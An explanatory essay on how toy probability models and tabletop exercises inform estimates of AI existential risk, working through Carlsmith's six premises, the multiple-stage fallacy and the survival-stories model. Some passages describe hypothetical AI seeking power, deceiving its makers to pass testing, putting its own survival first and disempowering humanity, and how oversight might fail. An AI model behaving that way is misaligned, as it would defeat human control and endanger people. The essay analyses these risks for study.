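# How simple models and strategy games shape expert beliefs about AI risk

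## Toy models, tabletop exercises and what counts as learning from them

People who study the risks of advanced AI often reason with deliberately simplified tools. Some are quantitative models with a handful of variables. Others are role-playing exercises in which participants act as governments, AI companies or an AI system and see where their decisions lead. Economists and military planners used both long before AI researchers did, and they have argued at length over what people can justifiably conclude from them.

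One quantitative example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which splits one route to existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects) into six premises. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six to get about 5 percent by 2070. A year later he put the figure above 10 percent.

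A tabletop exercise looks like a meeting. The AI researcher Steven Adler described one in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in June 2025. He sat at a conference table with about a dozen people, one of them playing the US President and another the President's chief of staff. Adler played the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values, and the roll made it misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from what its makers wanted. If forced to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

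### The terms

Carlsmith's calculation is a toy model. Such models are deliberately simplified, with few variables, and are meant to show how some assumptions lead to a result rather than to reproduce the world. His 5 percent is a point estimate, which is a single number for an uncertain quantity; "between 1 and 20 percent" would be a range.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, such as the chance that a flight leaves late given that it is snowing. Two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other, as with two coin tosses. Snow and late flights are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong chance of both happening. Suppose it snows on 10 percent of days, and flights leave late on 20 percent of all days but on 80 percent of snowy ones. The chance of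 both snow and a late flight on a given day is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8 percent. Someone who wrongly assumed independence would compute 0.10 × 0.20 and get 2 percent.

Adler took part in a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game in which people play assigned roles through an unfolding scenario. A facilitator runs the game and usually adjudicates it too, deciding what results from the players' actions by rule, dice or personal judgement. If the player acting as President orders a data centre shut down, somebody has to decide whether the order arrives in time. In *Position*, a paper on language models in wargames, Matlin (2026) warns that a model acting as adjudicator settles "what becomes simulated reality". A human adjudicator has the same power. Some designers leave adjudication out. For the *International Crisis Stability War Game*, Schneider put 580 players in 115 teams through two separate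 moves of a nuclear crisis and adjudicated nothing. A game like that records people's choices without showing them what those choices would have led to.

### Why anyone bothers

Nobody can estimate the probability that AI will permanently disempower humanity from past cases, as insurers do for car crashes, because it has never happened. Nobody can run the experiment either. Researchers can test parts of the problem in a laboratory, such as how a particular system behaves when it has a chance to deceive its users, but the whole problem involves governments, markets and future AI systems.

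Strategists were in much the same position at the start of the Cold War. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post on the period, policy theorists thought the nuclear standoff was so new that they had to study it separately from earlier, conventional conflicts. The RAND Corporation, the research organisation where much of American deterrence theory took shape, did a lot of the early work on crisis games.

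Carlsmith argues that people who fund research or write laws rely on some view of the future whether they state it or not, so declining to estimate does not remove the need for an estimate. His more modest argument for giving his own numbers is that "significant risk" means different things to different readers, while a number gives them something definite to disagree with. He also asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative.

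### How a false model can teach anything

A toy model omits nearly everything about the situation it represents, and much of what it includes is wrong. The economist Robert Sugden worried about this in his own field, and in *Credible Worlds* (2000) he asked what two models he admired had to do with the real world.

In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, each seller knows the quality of their own car, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. A car worth *q* to its owner is worth 1.5*q* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. Quality is spread evenly upwards from zero. At any price *p*, only people whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell, so the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 0.75*p* to a buyer. No buyer will pay *p* for that, and because the same holds at every price, the market collapses. If neither side knew the quality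 of individual cars, trade would go ahead.

The other was Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, an eight-by-eight grid with dimes and pennies scattered over it and some squares left empty. A coin stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it is moved to the nearest empty square that meets this condition, and the moves continue until every coin meets it. The coins end up sharply segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. Sugden tried it on a computer and got the same result.

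Strictly, this proves something only about imaginary cars and coins. Akerlof and Schelling wanted readers to believe something about real markets and cities. Sugden argues that readers can't deduce this from the models and must instead make an inductive leap from one case to others like it.

Robustness tests can partly support inferences from the checkerboard model to real cities. Changing the shape of the board, or the threshold for contentment, and seeing whether segregation survives shows which assumptions the result depends on. But these tests only compare models with other models, so Sugden also appeals to credibility. We readily infer from segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia to segregation in Cleveland because we take the three cities to be the same sort of place. We can include a checkerboard city among them if we can see it as a place that might have existed, given what we know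 about how people behave. Sugden compares it to a realistic novel, whose events never happened but whose characters still have to act like people. Nine years later, in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, Sugden (2009) weighed this account against two rivals, one on which models isolate the powers of single causes and one on which they only explore concepts.

The account fits AI risk less well than it fits housing. Schelling's readers already knew that American cities were segregated and had reason to think the mild preference was common, so they could use the model to connect the two. An AI catastrophe has not occurred, and the dispute is often about whether its supposed cause will operate (whether future systems will seek power, for instance). Credibility is also harder to judge. Readers can tell when a fictional house-hunter behaves oddly because they have known many people, but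 nobody has comparable experience with machines more capable than themselves. Sugden concedes that he has no complete account of credibility, and that economists tend to leave readers to judge by intuition whether a model's conclusions apply to the real world.

In the philosophy of science, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann's *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (2016) distinguishes embedded toy models from autonomous ones. An embedded model belongs to a well-confirmed theory. The standard example is a model of a single planet orbiting the sun. It ignores the other planets, but the modeller can use Newtonian mechanics to add them back and estimate how much they matter. Because of this theory, the model can help explain how something actually happens. An autonomous model has no such theory behind it. Schelling's checkerboard is one, and Reutlinger and colleagues argue that it is best read as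 explaining how segregation could come about.

Schelling's model of segregation is useful because it shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, gives later modellers something to improve, and is easy to teach. It does not identify the cause of segregation in Detroit, and adding detail does not necessarily fix that problem. Reutlinger and colleagues mention a model of unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, built on demographic data, and doubt that any researcher can hold it in mind well enough to understand unemployment through it.

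Models of AI catastrophe are autonomous in this sense, because there is no confirmed theory of how societies lose control of AI. Like the checkerboard model, they can't support a forecast on their own, so anyone who uses one to forecast needs support from outside the model.

### What a game adds

Schelling also wrote the classic defence of games, a 1987 essay called "The Role of War Games and Exercises". *Thomas Schelling* (2020), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, reproduces its main passages. Schelling begins with the ordinary advantages of games. They hold people's attention, let players try out policies they would not yet propose in earnest, and allow a player cast as a Russian leader to mock his own government without consequences. He then sets these advantages aside because none of them shows that a game can yield an insight that careful analysis could not.

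He thinks it can because of what he calls an impossibility theorem, which is that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An analyst working alone plays every side, so every side is limited to what the analyst can think of. An opposing player with separate information and aims makes moves that the analyst did not come up with.

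Schelling had made a related point years earlier in an exchange of drafts with two RAND colleagues, reprinted in *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). Someone who hides a face in a drawing cannot judge how hard it is to find, because he cannot help seeing it. He has to show the drawing to somebody else. Similarly, someone who sends a threat or signal already knows what it means, so he cannot judge how clear it is to others.

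The argument is sound, but it establishes less than people sometimes take from it. Five players will think of things that one analyst would miss, but some things will occur to none of them, and the designer's rules may leave no room for others. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975), a RAND study, examined a planning game that RAND had run six times in 1962, in which two sides built up their forces over ten years. It compared the results with what the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build. The main reasons for the differences included changes of policy and new technologies that nobody had foreseen. The game was meant for orientation, not forecasting, and had no role-playing, so it does not test the kind of exercise Schelling had most in mind. The warning still applies to AI, since most of the subject is unforeseen technology.

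### Three ways to change a belief

People who change their minds after using a model or a game may have noticed a consequence of what they already thought, come across a possibility they had never considered, or come to find an outcome vivid and familiar. These changes can feel alike, but they need quite different justifications.

First, a toy model can show people the consequences of what they already believe. Suppose someone believes that a disaster requires six steps, that each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, and that the disaster is very likely. Multiplying 0.8 by itself six times gives 26 percent, so the beliefs conflict. Finding the conflict requires no new facts about the world. The model does not even have to represent anything. *Talk about toy models*, a 2017 paper built around a simple model from statistical physics, defends toy models that are useful without doing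 so.

This kind of change is justified when the derivation is correct and the person actually held the assumptions, including structural ones, such as that the disaster needs all six steps. Even then, logic does not determine which belief to revise. One person will accept the 26 percent, while another will decide, perhaps rightly, that the steps are more than 80 percent likely or that the disaster could happen without one of them. A reader who adopts the modeller's probabilities along with the conclusion is instead trusting the modeller's judgement, which then needs to be defended.

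According to Schelling's theorem, a game can bring up a possibility that the players had not thought of. *A focus on gaming for research*, RAND's brochure about its own games, traces the idea of the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a game in 1961. RAND has an interest in telling that story, but the example shows what a good result looks like. Once somebody has thought of a direct line between the two leaders, anyone can examine the idea on its merits, regardless of its origin in a game.

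A player's change of belief is justified if the possibility the game raised still looks plausible when examined outside the game. The player then has reason to take seriously something they had ignored, and to look for evidence of how likely it is. They can't read that likelihood off the game's results. If nine groups out of ten end in war, that result reflects those players, that scenario and that adjudicator. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language (2021)* recounts that in RAND's first political-military games, in the 1950s, the mathematicians who played were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Neither group's record is an estimate of how often real governments would launch.

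Vividness is the hardest to assess, because games are so good at creating it. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* reports an argument by the war-gaming specialists Peter Perla and Ed McGrady that war games draw their power from storytelling, which gives players a stake in winning and losing. Arguments on paper often lack that power. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 forum post, recounts that its writer found a well-known case for AI doom intellectually convincing in 2022, but "it didn't feel that real" and the writer did little about it. The risk felt real only after an incident involving OpenAI, the model-hosting company Hugging Face and a swarm of AI agents. That incident was evidence as well as a vivid experience because it really happened, whereas a game can make a risk feel real without any actual event behind it.

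Robert Levine, the critic whom Schelling and Jones were answering in the RAND exchange, feared in 1964 that players who spent hours inside one plausible scenario and none inside the alternatives would come to think it probable. Familiarity alone is no reason to raise a probability. It may be a reason to act for someone who already accepted the argument but had never let it affect their plans, and rehearsal has practical value for officials who might one day face the real thing. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask players what they now know that they could write down for someone who was not there. If they can name a missing step in an argument or an option they had overlooked, others can judge it. Adler's dice could as easily have come up the other way, and the same dozen people might have gone home reassured, so players who can report only that catastrophe feels closer should return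 to the estimate they held before the game.

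## Carlsmith's six premises and the survival-stories model

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. The report is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and its model of the world is accurate enough to represent what it could gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so Carlsmith expects a system with the wrong objectives would often have a reason to seek it.

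### The six premises

All six premises concern the years up to 2070, and the probabilities are conditional.

1. People will be able to build APS systems, and to afford them: 65 percent. This rests on forecasts of AI progress that Carlsmith does not defend in the report, and he invites readers to put in their own number.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80 percent. The other 20 percent is mostly the chance that collections of specialised tools can do the same jobs without planning or strategic awareness.
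3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage between them: 65 percent.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

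The product is 5.1 percent. The two 40 percent estimates, for the third and fifth premises, lower it the most. On the third, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it will actually meet. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, unless they were actively deceiving their makers. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from ending human control.

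Carlsmith did not find the total very stable, since his lowest and highest plausible values for the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. Later modellers tried giving each premise a range from the start. He also had two doubts about the exercise as a whole. The story struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such specific predictions usually turn out wrong. The second doubt was that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

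The first premise alone can't explain why he raised his estimate to above 10 percent in May 2022. Even if that premise were certain, the product would be only about 8 percent. He had also become more worried about the later premises, unless he was adding a good deal for scenarios outside the six.

### What divided the reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft, and Carlsmith published twelve of their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Seven of the twelve totals fall between 0.4 and 12 percent. The lowest is 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest is more than 77 percent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI.

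Reviewers disputed the incentives premise least. Eleven gave it a separate probability, and all but Thorstad put it at 50 percent or more. Reviewers disagreed more about whether alignment is hard (from 0.1 to 80 percent) and whether serious failures would grow into the disempowerment of humanity (from half a percent or less to 95 percent). Timelines also varied widely. One reviewer gave a 10 percent chance of APS systems by 2070, and another gave more than 99 percent.

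Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting firm Good Judgment to put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate past forecasts. The table shows their median answers alongside the answers of Carlsmith and two reviewers, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. All figures are percentages.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
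|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and affordable | 65 | 30 | 77 | 80 |
| Strong incentives | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Alignment much harder | 40 | 15 | 75 | 58 |
| Trillion-dollar failures | 65 | 50 | 90 | 25 |
| Humanity disempowered | 40 | 30 | 95 | 5 |
| Existential catastrophe | 95 | 75 | 98 | 40 |
| Product of the six | 5 | 0.4 | 44 | 0.2 |
| Overall estimate given | 5 | 0.4 | 65 | 1 |

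Kokotajlo gives every premise a higher probability than Garfinkel does, but never more than five times as high. The product of his six probabilities is still more than a hundred times as large as Garfinkel's, because moderate disagreements in the same direction compound. Reviewers' disagreements usually do run in the same direction across the premises. Kokotajlo and another reviewer, Eli Lifland, are never below Carlsmith on any premise, while Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner are never above him. This pattern would make sense if a few general beliefs, for example about how suddenly AI abilities will jump or how well governments cope with emergencies, shaped all six answers.

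The superforecasters are an exception to this pattern. They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build APS systems and find them hard to align, but they were much more confident that the systems would stay under control. Their 1 percent estimate did not change his view much, because he had not found their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their record on questions that take decades to resolve.

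Kokotajlo's overall estimate is well above the product of his own six answers, and he gave the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason. Garfinkel let his product stand, but wrote afterwards that it had surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of percent. The superforecasters' row in the table is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because the median of 21 people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Still, someone whose steps multiply to 0.4 percent but whose intuitive estimate is 2 percent has made a mistake in at least one of them, and the arithmetic doesn't show which.

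### Multiplying is exact

A common complaint about Carlsmith's method is that it treats the premises as independent. The formula assumes nothing of the kind. In symbols, the probability of B given A is:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Repeating the step for a third event, a fourth and so on gives the whole chain:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

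The formula holds for any six events, even if their causes are related. Errors arise when someone estimates the fifth step by how likely it looks today, instead of how likely it would look to someone who had already seen the first four come true.

The difference can be very large. Suppose a disaster needs six steps, and the world is either fragile, where each step has a 90 percent chance of happening, or sturdy, where each has a 10 percent chance. As far as anyone can tell, the two are equally likely. Anyone who doesn't know which world they live in will correctly give each step, considered alone, a 50 percent chance. Multiplying those six chances together gives 1.6 percent.

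The true figure is 26.6 percent, seventeen times the naive answer. It is the average of the probabilities that all six steps happen in a fragile world, which is 0.9⁶ or 53.1 percent, and in a sturdy world, which is 0.1⁶ or one in a million.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives the same result if each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The first step has a 50 percent chance. It is nine times as likely in a fragile world, so seeing it happen moves the odds of living in one from even to nine to one. The chance of the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. After two steps the world is almost certainly fragile, and the third step is 89 percent likely. The remaining three are each about 90 percent likely. The product of 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 is about 26.6 percent.

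The steps are independent within each world, but they are linked overall because nobody knows which world it is. An exchange between Carlsmith and one of his reviewers suggests what the hidden fact might be for AI. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, doubted that many different AI systems would all go wrong together. He expected them to keep one another in check, much as competition restrains Amazon, and thought that developers could easily set one system to fight another. Carlsmith replied that an obvious reason for them to go wrong together is that nobody may have worked out how to align such systems, in which case everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

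That fact also affects several premises at once. If alignment remains unsolved, the third, fourth and fifth premises are all more likely. The fifth is more likely because people trying to contain a rogue system will have no trustworthy system of comparable ability to help them. A forecaster who puts the fifth premise at 40 percent should be estimating its probability in this situation, not its average across all the situations that might arise.

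Links between steps can also lower the total probability. Carlsmith thinks a very damaging AI failure might set off recalls, new laws and even international bans, and he compares this to the retreat from nuclear power after its accidents. That reaction would make the fifth premise less likely once the fourth had come true, and ignoring this effect makes the total too high. But damage on that scale would also mean that people had not responded properly to earlier warnings, which is a reason to think the fifth premise more likely. Which effect is stronger depends on politics and can't be settled by a formula.

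### The multiple-stage fallacy

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy about ten years ago. The fallacy is to split an event into many steps and give each a probability that is too low given that the earlier ones happened, which makes the whole event look unlikely. In the standard example, from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly 2 percent. But a candidate who has survived three such stages has better than even odds at the fourth. Trump won the nomination, though one surprise does not refute a 2 percent estimate.

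Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted by his MIRI colleague Max Harms, describes three errors. People do not revise their picture of the world enough as they pass each stage, which is the error in the worked example. They forget that there may be other routes to the outcome, so they list some optional steps as required. They also favour middling probabilities, and multiplying enough of these drives the overall probability of almost anything towards zero.

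The last of these errors would do damage even if the steps had no common cause. Suppose that an event is 90 percent likely and somebody splits it into ten steps. To recover the right answer they need to average almost 99 percent per step. A careful person who feels that 95 is as high as anyone should go will get 60 percent. One commenter on the reviews of Carlsmith's report pushed this to absurdity by proposing an extra premise, that the vacuum of space has not decayed and destroyed the universe in the meantime. Ten such premises at a humble 99 percent each take a tenth off any estimate. Yet leaving a premise out altogether amounts to giving it 100 percent, and nobody objects to that. (Psychologists have run experiments on how splitting an event into parts changes people's estimates.)

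Carlsmith concedes that some steps on his list are optional. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that falls short of his definition might seize power anyway. He therefore calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two. If that is about right, optional steps are a minor problem for his estimate, and any large error must be in the conditional probabilities.

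Carlsmith tried to guard against such errors by rewriting the argument with only three premises: APS systems become possible (65 percent), aligning them proves much harder than building attractive but misaligned ones (35 percent), and the misaligned ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20 percent). The product is again about 5 percent. He also reworded the premises so that each described something going well. He admits that the check is weaker than it looks, because he had grown used to thinking in six steps and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

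Soares used this shorter version in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and gave the three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. He thought this was too low, because he had answered quickly without properly correcting for the multiple-stage fallacy, and because he saw some chance of catastrophe in scenarios where one of the premises is false. Since he and Carlsmith both multiplied probabilities for the same three premises, the gap between 5 and 77 percent must come from their different beliefs about AI, as Soares said in the review.

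One of them is that abilities arrive in jumps. Soares argues that someone who has worked out 90 percent of how to build a self-replicating nanomachine does not get 90 percent of the benefit. Carlsmith answered that early aeroplanes were poor and improved gradually, and wondered why machine intelligence should be different. Anyone who sides with Soares will expect fewer survivable accidents to learn from and less time to react, so this one belief raises the probability they give to several premises.

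People who use stage-by-stage estimates have a fair reply. The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities is not in itself a fallacy. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and people who judge them in one go can be too impressed by a detailed story to notice how many separate claims it contains. Carlsmith adds that a possible bias in one method is not evidence that another method is better, and that an argument with only two or three premises may be hiding its steps. A critic therefore needs to do more than count the stages and say "multiple-stage fallacy". They need to explain why a particular probability should be higher given the earlier steps, or describe how the outcome could happen without one of the steps.

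### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6 percent

A dispute in 2026 shows how hard that is to do cleanly. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He split the danger into five stages, each with a chance of escape. He estimated a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds such systems and a 70 percent chance that ordinary training makes them safe without special effort. If it doesn't, he gave more sophisticated alignment methods a 70 percent chance of working. If those failed too, he saw a 60 percent chance that a near miss would frighten people into shutting the systems down, and after that a 20 percent chance that the AI would be unable to defeat humanity. Catastrophe happens only if all five escapes fail,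 so his estimates give it a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent.

The Bulldog had anticipated the objection. He agreed that people can make nearly anything look improbable by combining many stages with false modesty about each, and that the Trump forecast had gone wrong in this way. He said he had avoided the mistake by explicitly assuming at each stage that the earlier escapes had failed.

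Harms replied that saying so is not the same as doing it, and accused the Bulldog of all three of Yudkowsky's errors. He was especially annoyed by an appeal to "the outside view on each step", which means applying a general presumption of uncertainty to each stage separately. To show the flaw, he used the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. For humanity to survive superintelligence for a century, it has to survive every year. Nobody knows much about 2093, so a 99 percent chance of survival sounds like a modest guess for that year and for each of the others. Over a hundred years, that gives a 63 percent chance of extinction. Harms does not believe this calculation, but uses it to argue that the same false modesty can produce whichever conclusion the choice of stages favours.

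He also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. For example, a person might use a perfectly obedient AI to kill everyone, or people might gradually lose power to AI systems that outcompete them. The Bulldog had estimated misuse separately, at 8 percent.

The Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70 percent chance of success, and gives the same chance to the more sophisticated methods that would be needed if it failed. The second figure should reflect that everyone would by then have learnt that alignment is harder than they expected. Perhaps he first put the better methods at 85 percent and marked them down, which would be reasonable. If he did not, and the figure should be 40 percent, the total doubles to 5.2. The two men disagree about how much the failure of one method reveals about the prospects of the next, which is an engineering question they can argue about without mentioning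 fallacies.

The Bulldog considers 2.6 percent insanely high. He thinks people are more likely to die from AI than in a car accident, and he urges readers to look for jobs in alignment research.

### Four survival stories

The Bulldog's estimate has an unusual shape. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong, while the Bulldog lists what might save us and works out the chance that none of it does. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper that first came out in a journal in 2025, build a general model on that plan. They start from a two-step argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the steps must have failed, and the paper describes four ways for that to happen:

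- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** some of them do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They picture the four survival stories as slices of Swiss cheese, an image safety engineers use for layers of protection. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

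Cappelen and colleagues think that optimists have escaped scrutiny. Stories of destruction sound speculative, so readers look for flaws in them without asking whether their own story of survival is any less speculative. Cappelen and colleagues think each survival story has a serious problem. Money and talent are flowing into AI and its abilities keep growing, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban would need the whole world to agree, but every country has a motive to cheat. AI systems will compete with people for resources, and people will try to control them, so their goals are likely to clash with ours. Oversight has to be almost perfect because the paper covers the next few thousand years, and small risks would add up over that time.

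That last argument resembles the one Harms invented to show how stages mislead. It is sound if each century brings new and largely separate dangers, as the authors expect. But if oversight had worked for five hundred years, that would be a reason to trust it in the next century, and the risks would accumulate more slowly.

If each of the four layers has a 50 percent chance of failing, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance of failing, it is 66 percent. To get below 1 percent, a reader has to believe that each story has on average at least a 68 percent chance of success, even after the ones before it have failed. The authors think it is unreasonable to be confident enough to rule out a significant risk. Whether 68 percent is unreasonable depends on how much weight a reader gives to their objections to each story.

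A reader who gives every speculative claim about the future a 10 percent chance will reach very different estimates under the two models. With Carlsmith's six premises, this reader will put the risk at one in a million, but with the four survival stories the estimate rises to 66 percent, because the speculative claims are now the reassuring ones. The survival-stories model also distorts the estimates of readers who dislike extreme numbers. If they suspect that each story is 90 percent likely to fail but write down 50 percent because it feels more moderate, they cut their risk estimate from 66 percent to 6 percent. An optimist who suspects that each story is 10 percent likely to fail and also writes 50 percent raises the estimate from 0.01 percent to 6 percent. Hedging draws everyone towards the same figure, which depends on the number of stories.

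Cappelen and colleagues say that the strength of their model depends on how reliable the layers are and on whether the holes in them are independent. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, adds that it also depends on how many layers there are and whether the layers themselves are independent. Some defences against Covid were independent, since a government could close the borders whether or not anyone washed their hands. Alignment and oversight are not independent in that way, because the best tool for overseeing a very powerful AI may well be another AI, and that only works if the other AI is aligned.

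In Grossi's first example, half of all possible oversight methods rely on aligned AI. Those methods are unavailable once alignment has failed, so oversight's chance of success drops from 50 to 25 percent, and the probability of destruction rises from 6.25 to about 9.4 percent. In his second example, a third of the methods rely on aligned AI and another third on a research ban, so two thirds are unavailable by the time oversight is needed, and the probability of destruction is 10.4 percent. Both calculations leave the formula unchanged, since it already used conditional probabilities. Grossi has shown that "50 percent at each layer" is not as neutral a starting point as it appears, but his own fractions are just as arbitrary, and he admits that the principle behind them is controversial.

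Grossi's more basic objection is about the number of layers. Cappelen and colleagues suggest covering anything they have missed with an extra category for other survival stories. At even odds, this fifth layer halves the estimate to about 3 percent. But if the category contains four separate stories, each also at even odds, the estimate falls to 0.4 percent. Because the number of missing stories is unknown, Grossi concludes that the probability of doom can have neither a definite value nor a definite range, and can only be stated under some assumption about those stories.

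He also doubts that the strength of each layer stays fixed while people rely on it. An attempted ban that eventually fails might have reduced funding for safety research in the meantime, leaving people worse at oversight than if they had never tried a ban. He thinks something like this happened to nuclear power, where accidents slowed the development of safer reactors. A simple product can account for this effect with a low enough figure for oversight, but it doesn't show that trying to strengthen one layer might weaken another.

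That omission matters because the model is most useful for choosing what to do, which doesn't require an estimate of the overall risk. A technical plateau requires no action. People who hope for a ban should prepare to use the next serious AI accident to win one, a strategy Cappelen and colleagues call accident leveraging. They have since had to clarify that they do not recommend causing accidents. People who hope for alignment have a reason to treat AI systems well, and those who hope for oversight should invest in ways to detect and stop bad systems. These recommendations partly conflict, because a safety team that prevents every small accident also removes the opportunities to win a ban.

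### Which outcome needs everything to go right?

In a conjunctive model, the outcome happens only if all of several conditions hold, while in a disjunctive model any one of them is enough. Carlsmith's model of catastrophe is conjunctive. The survival-stories model is disjunctive about survival, because humanity survives if any one story is true. It is therefore conjunctive about destruction, which requires every story to fail. Both models calculate the probability of catastrophe by multiplying several probabilities together, so middling inputs produce a low result.

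The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in a commentary on *AI Survival Stories* that the two models err in opposite directions when their lists are incomplete. If Carlsmith has overlooked a route to catastrophe, his estimate is too low, and if Cappelen and colleagues have overlooked a route to survival, theirs is too high. Dung thinks they have overlooked one, in which many superhuman systems exist, most of them misaligned, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Human beings have avoided destroying one another in roughly this way. Dung suggests treating a Carlsmith-style estimate as a lower bound on the risk and a survival-stories estimate as an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

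Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this in principle and were happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story, but they doubted that it changes much. Someone guessing whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a cancelled babysitter and a better invitation, and the friend will rarely have a different excuse. But people know the usual excuses because they have seen many friends skip parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence.

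Dung's bounds also hold only if their inputs are right. The superforecasters would reject Carlsmith's 5 percent as a lower bound, because they think several of his conditional probabilities are far too high. The two totals also measure different things at present. Carlsmith's covers the period to 2070 and counts any permanent disempowerment of humanity. Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and do not count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people largely free in their own lives.

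Soares objects to both models because he thinks survival is the outcome that needs everything to go right. In his comments on Carlsmith, he says somebody must deploy a powerful AI in a way that decisively prevents every other AI from destroying the planet, and must then pass control to a process that will use the future well. An AI indifferent to people has a far wider choice of actions, most of them cruder and easier. On this view catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning that a failure at any point will bring it about. Lifland raised a similar worry in his review. He argued that Carlsmith's premises are about avoiding a disaster, when the real task is to reach a condition in which disaster has become very unlikely, and that many different people could prevent humanity from reaching it.

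Soares's task can be split into three requirements: building a powerful AI that does what its makers want, using it to stop the others, and handing over control well. A hypothetical reader with no opinions would give each requirement a 50 percent chance of being met.

| Question put to the reader | Number of 50s | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Will all of Carlsmith's premises come true? | 6 | 1.6 percent |
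| Will all the survival stories fail? | 4 | 6 percent |
| Will any of Soares's three requirements fail? | 3 | 87.5 percent |

The three answers differ only because the questions are arranged differently, and none of them adds information about AI. The right arrangement depends on whether people could recover from a serious failure. Carlsmith thinks they often could. He expects that misaligned systems will steal money or seize infrastructure, that people will eventually contain these incidents, and that laws and practices will then tighten. If he is right, humanity gets several chances, and it makes sense to multiply the probabilities that each one fails. Soares thinks that few levels of ability would make an AI strong enough to cause a great disaster but still too weak to win. If so, humanity probably wouldn't recover from the first serious failure, and would have to meet every requirement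 for survival at the first attempt.

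## Froolow's rebuild: ranges in place of single probabilities

Carlsmith multiplied six single probabilities, although he was unsure of each one. To include that uncertainty in the calculation, the health economist Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, kept Carlsmith's structure in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* but gave each step a range of probabilities. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was 1.6 percent. Bates's main claim is that we more likely than not live in a world where this risk is below 3 percent. The essay won $25,000 in a contest for challenges to Open Philanthropy's views on AI, though Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

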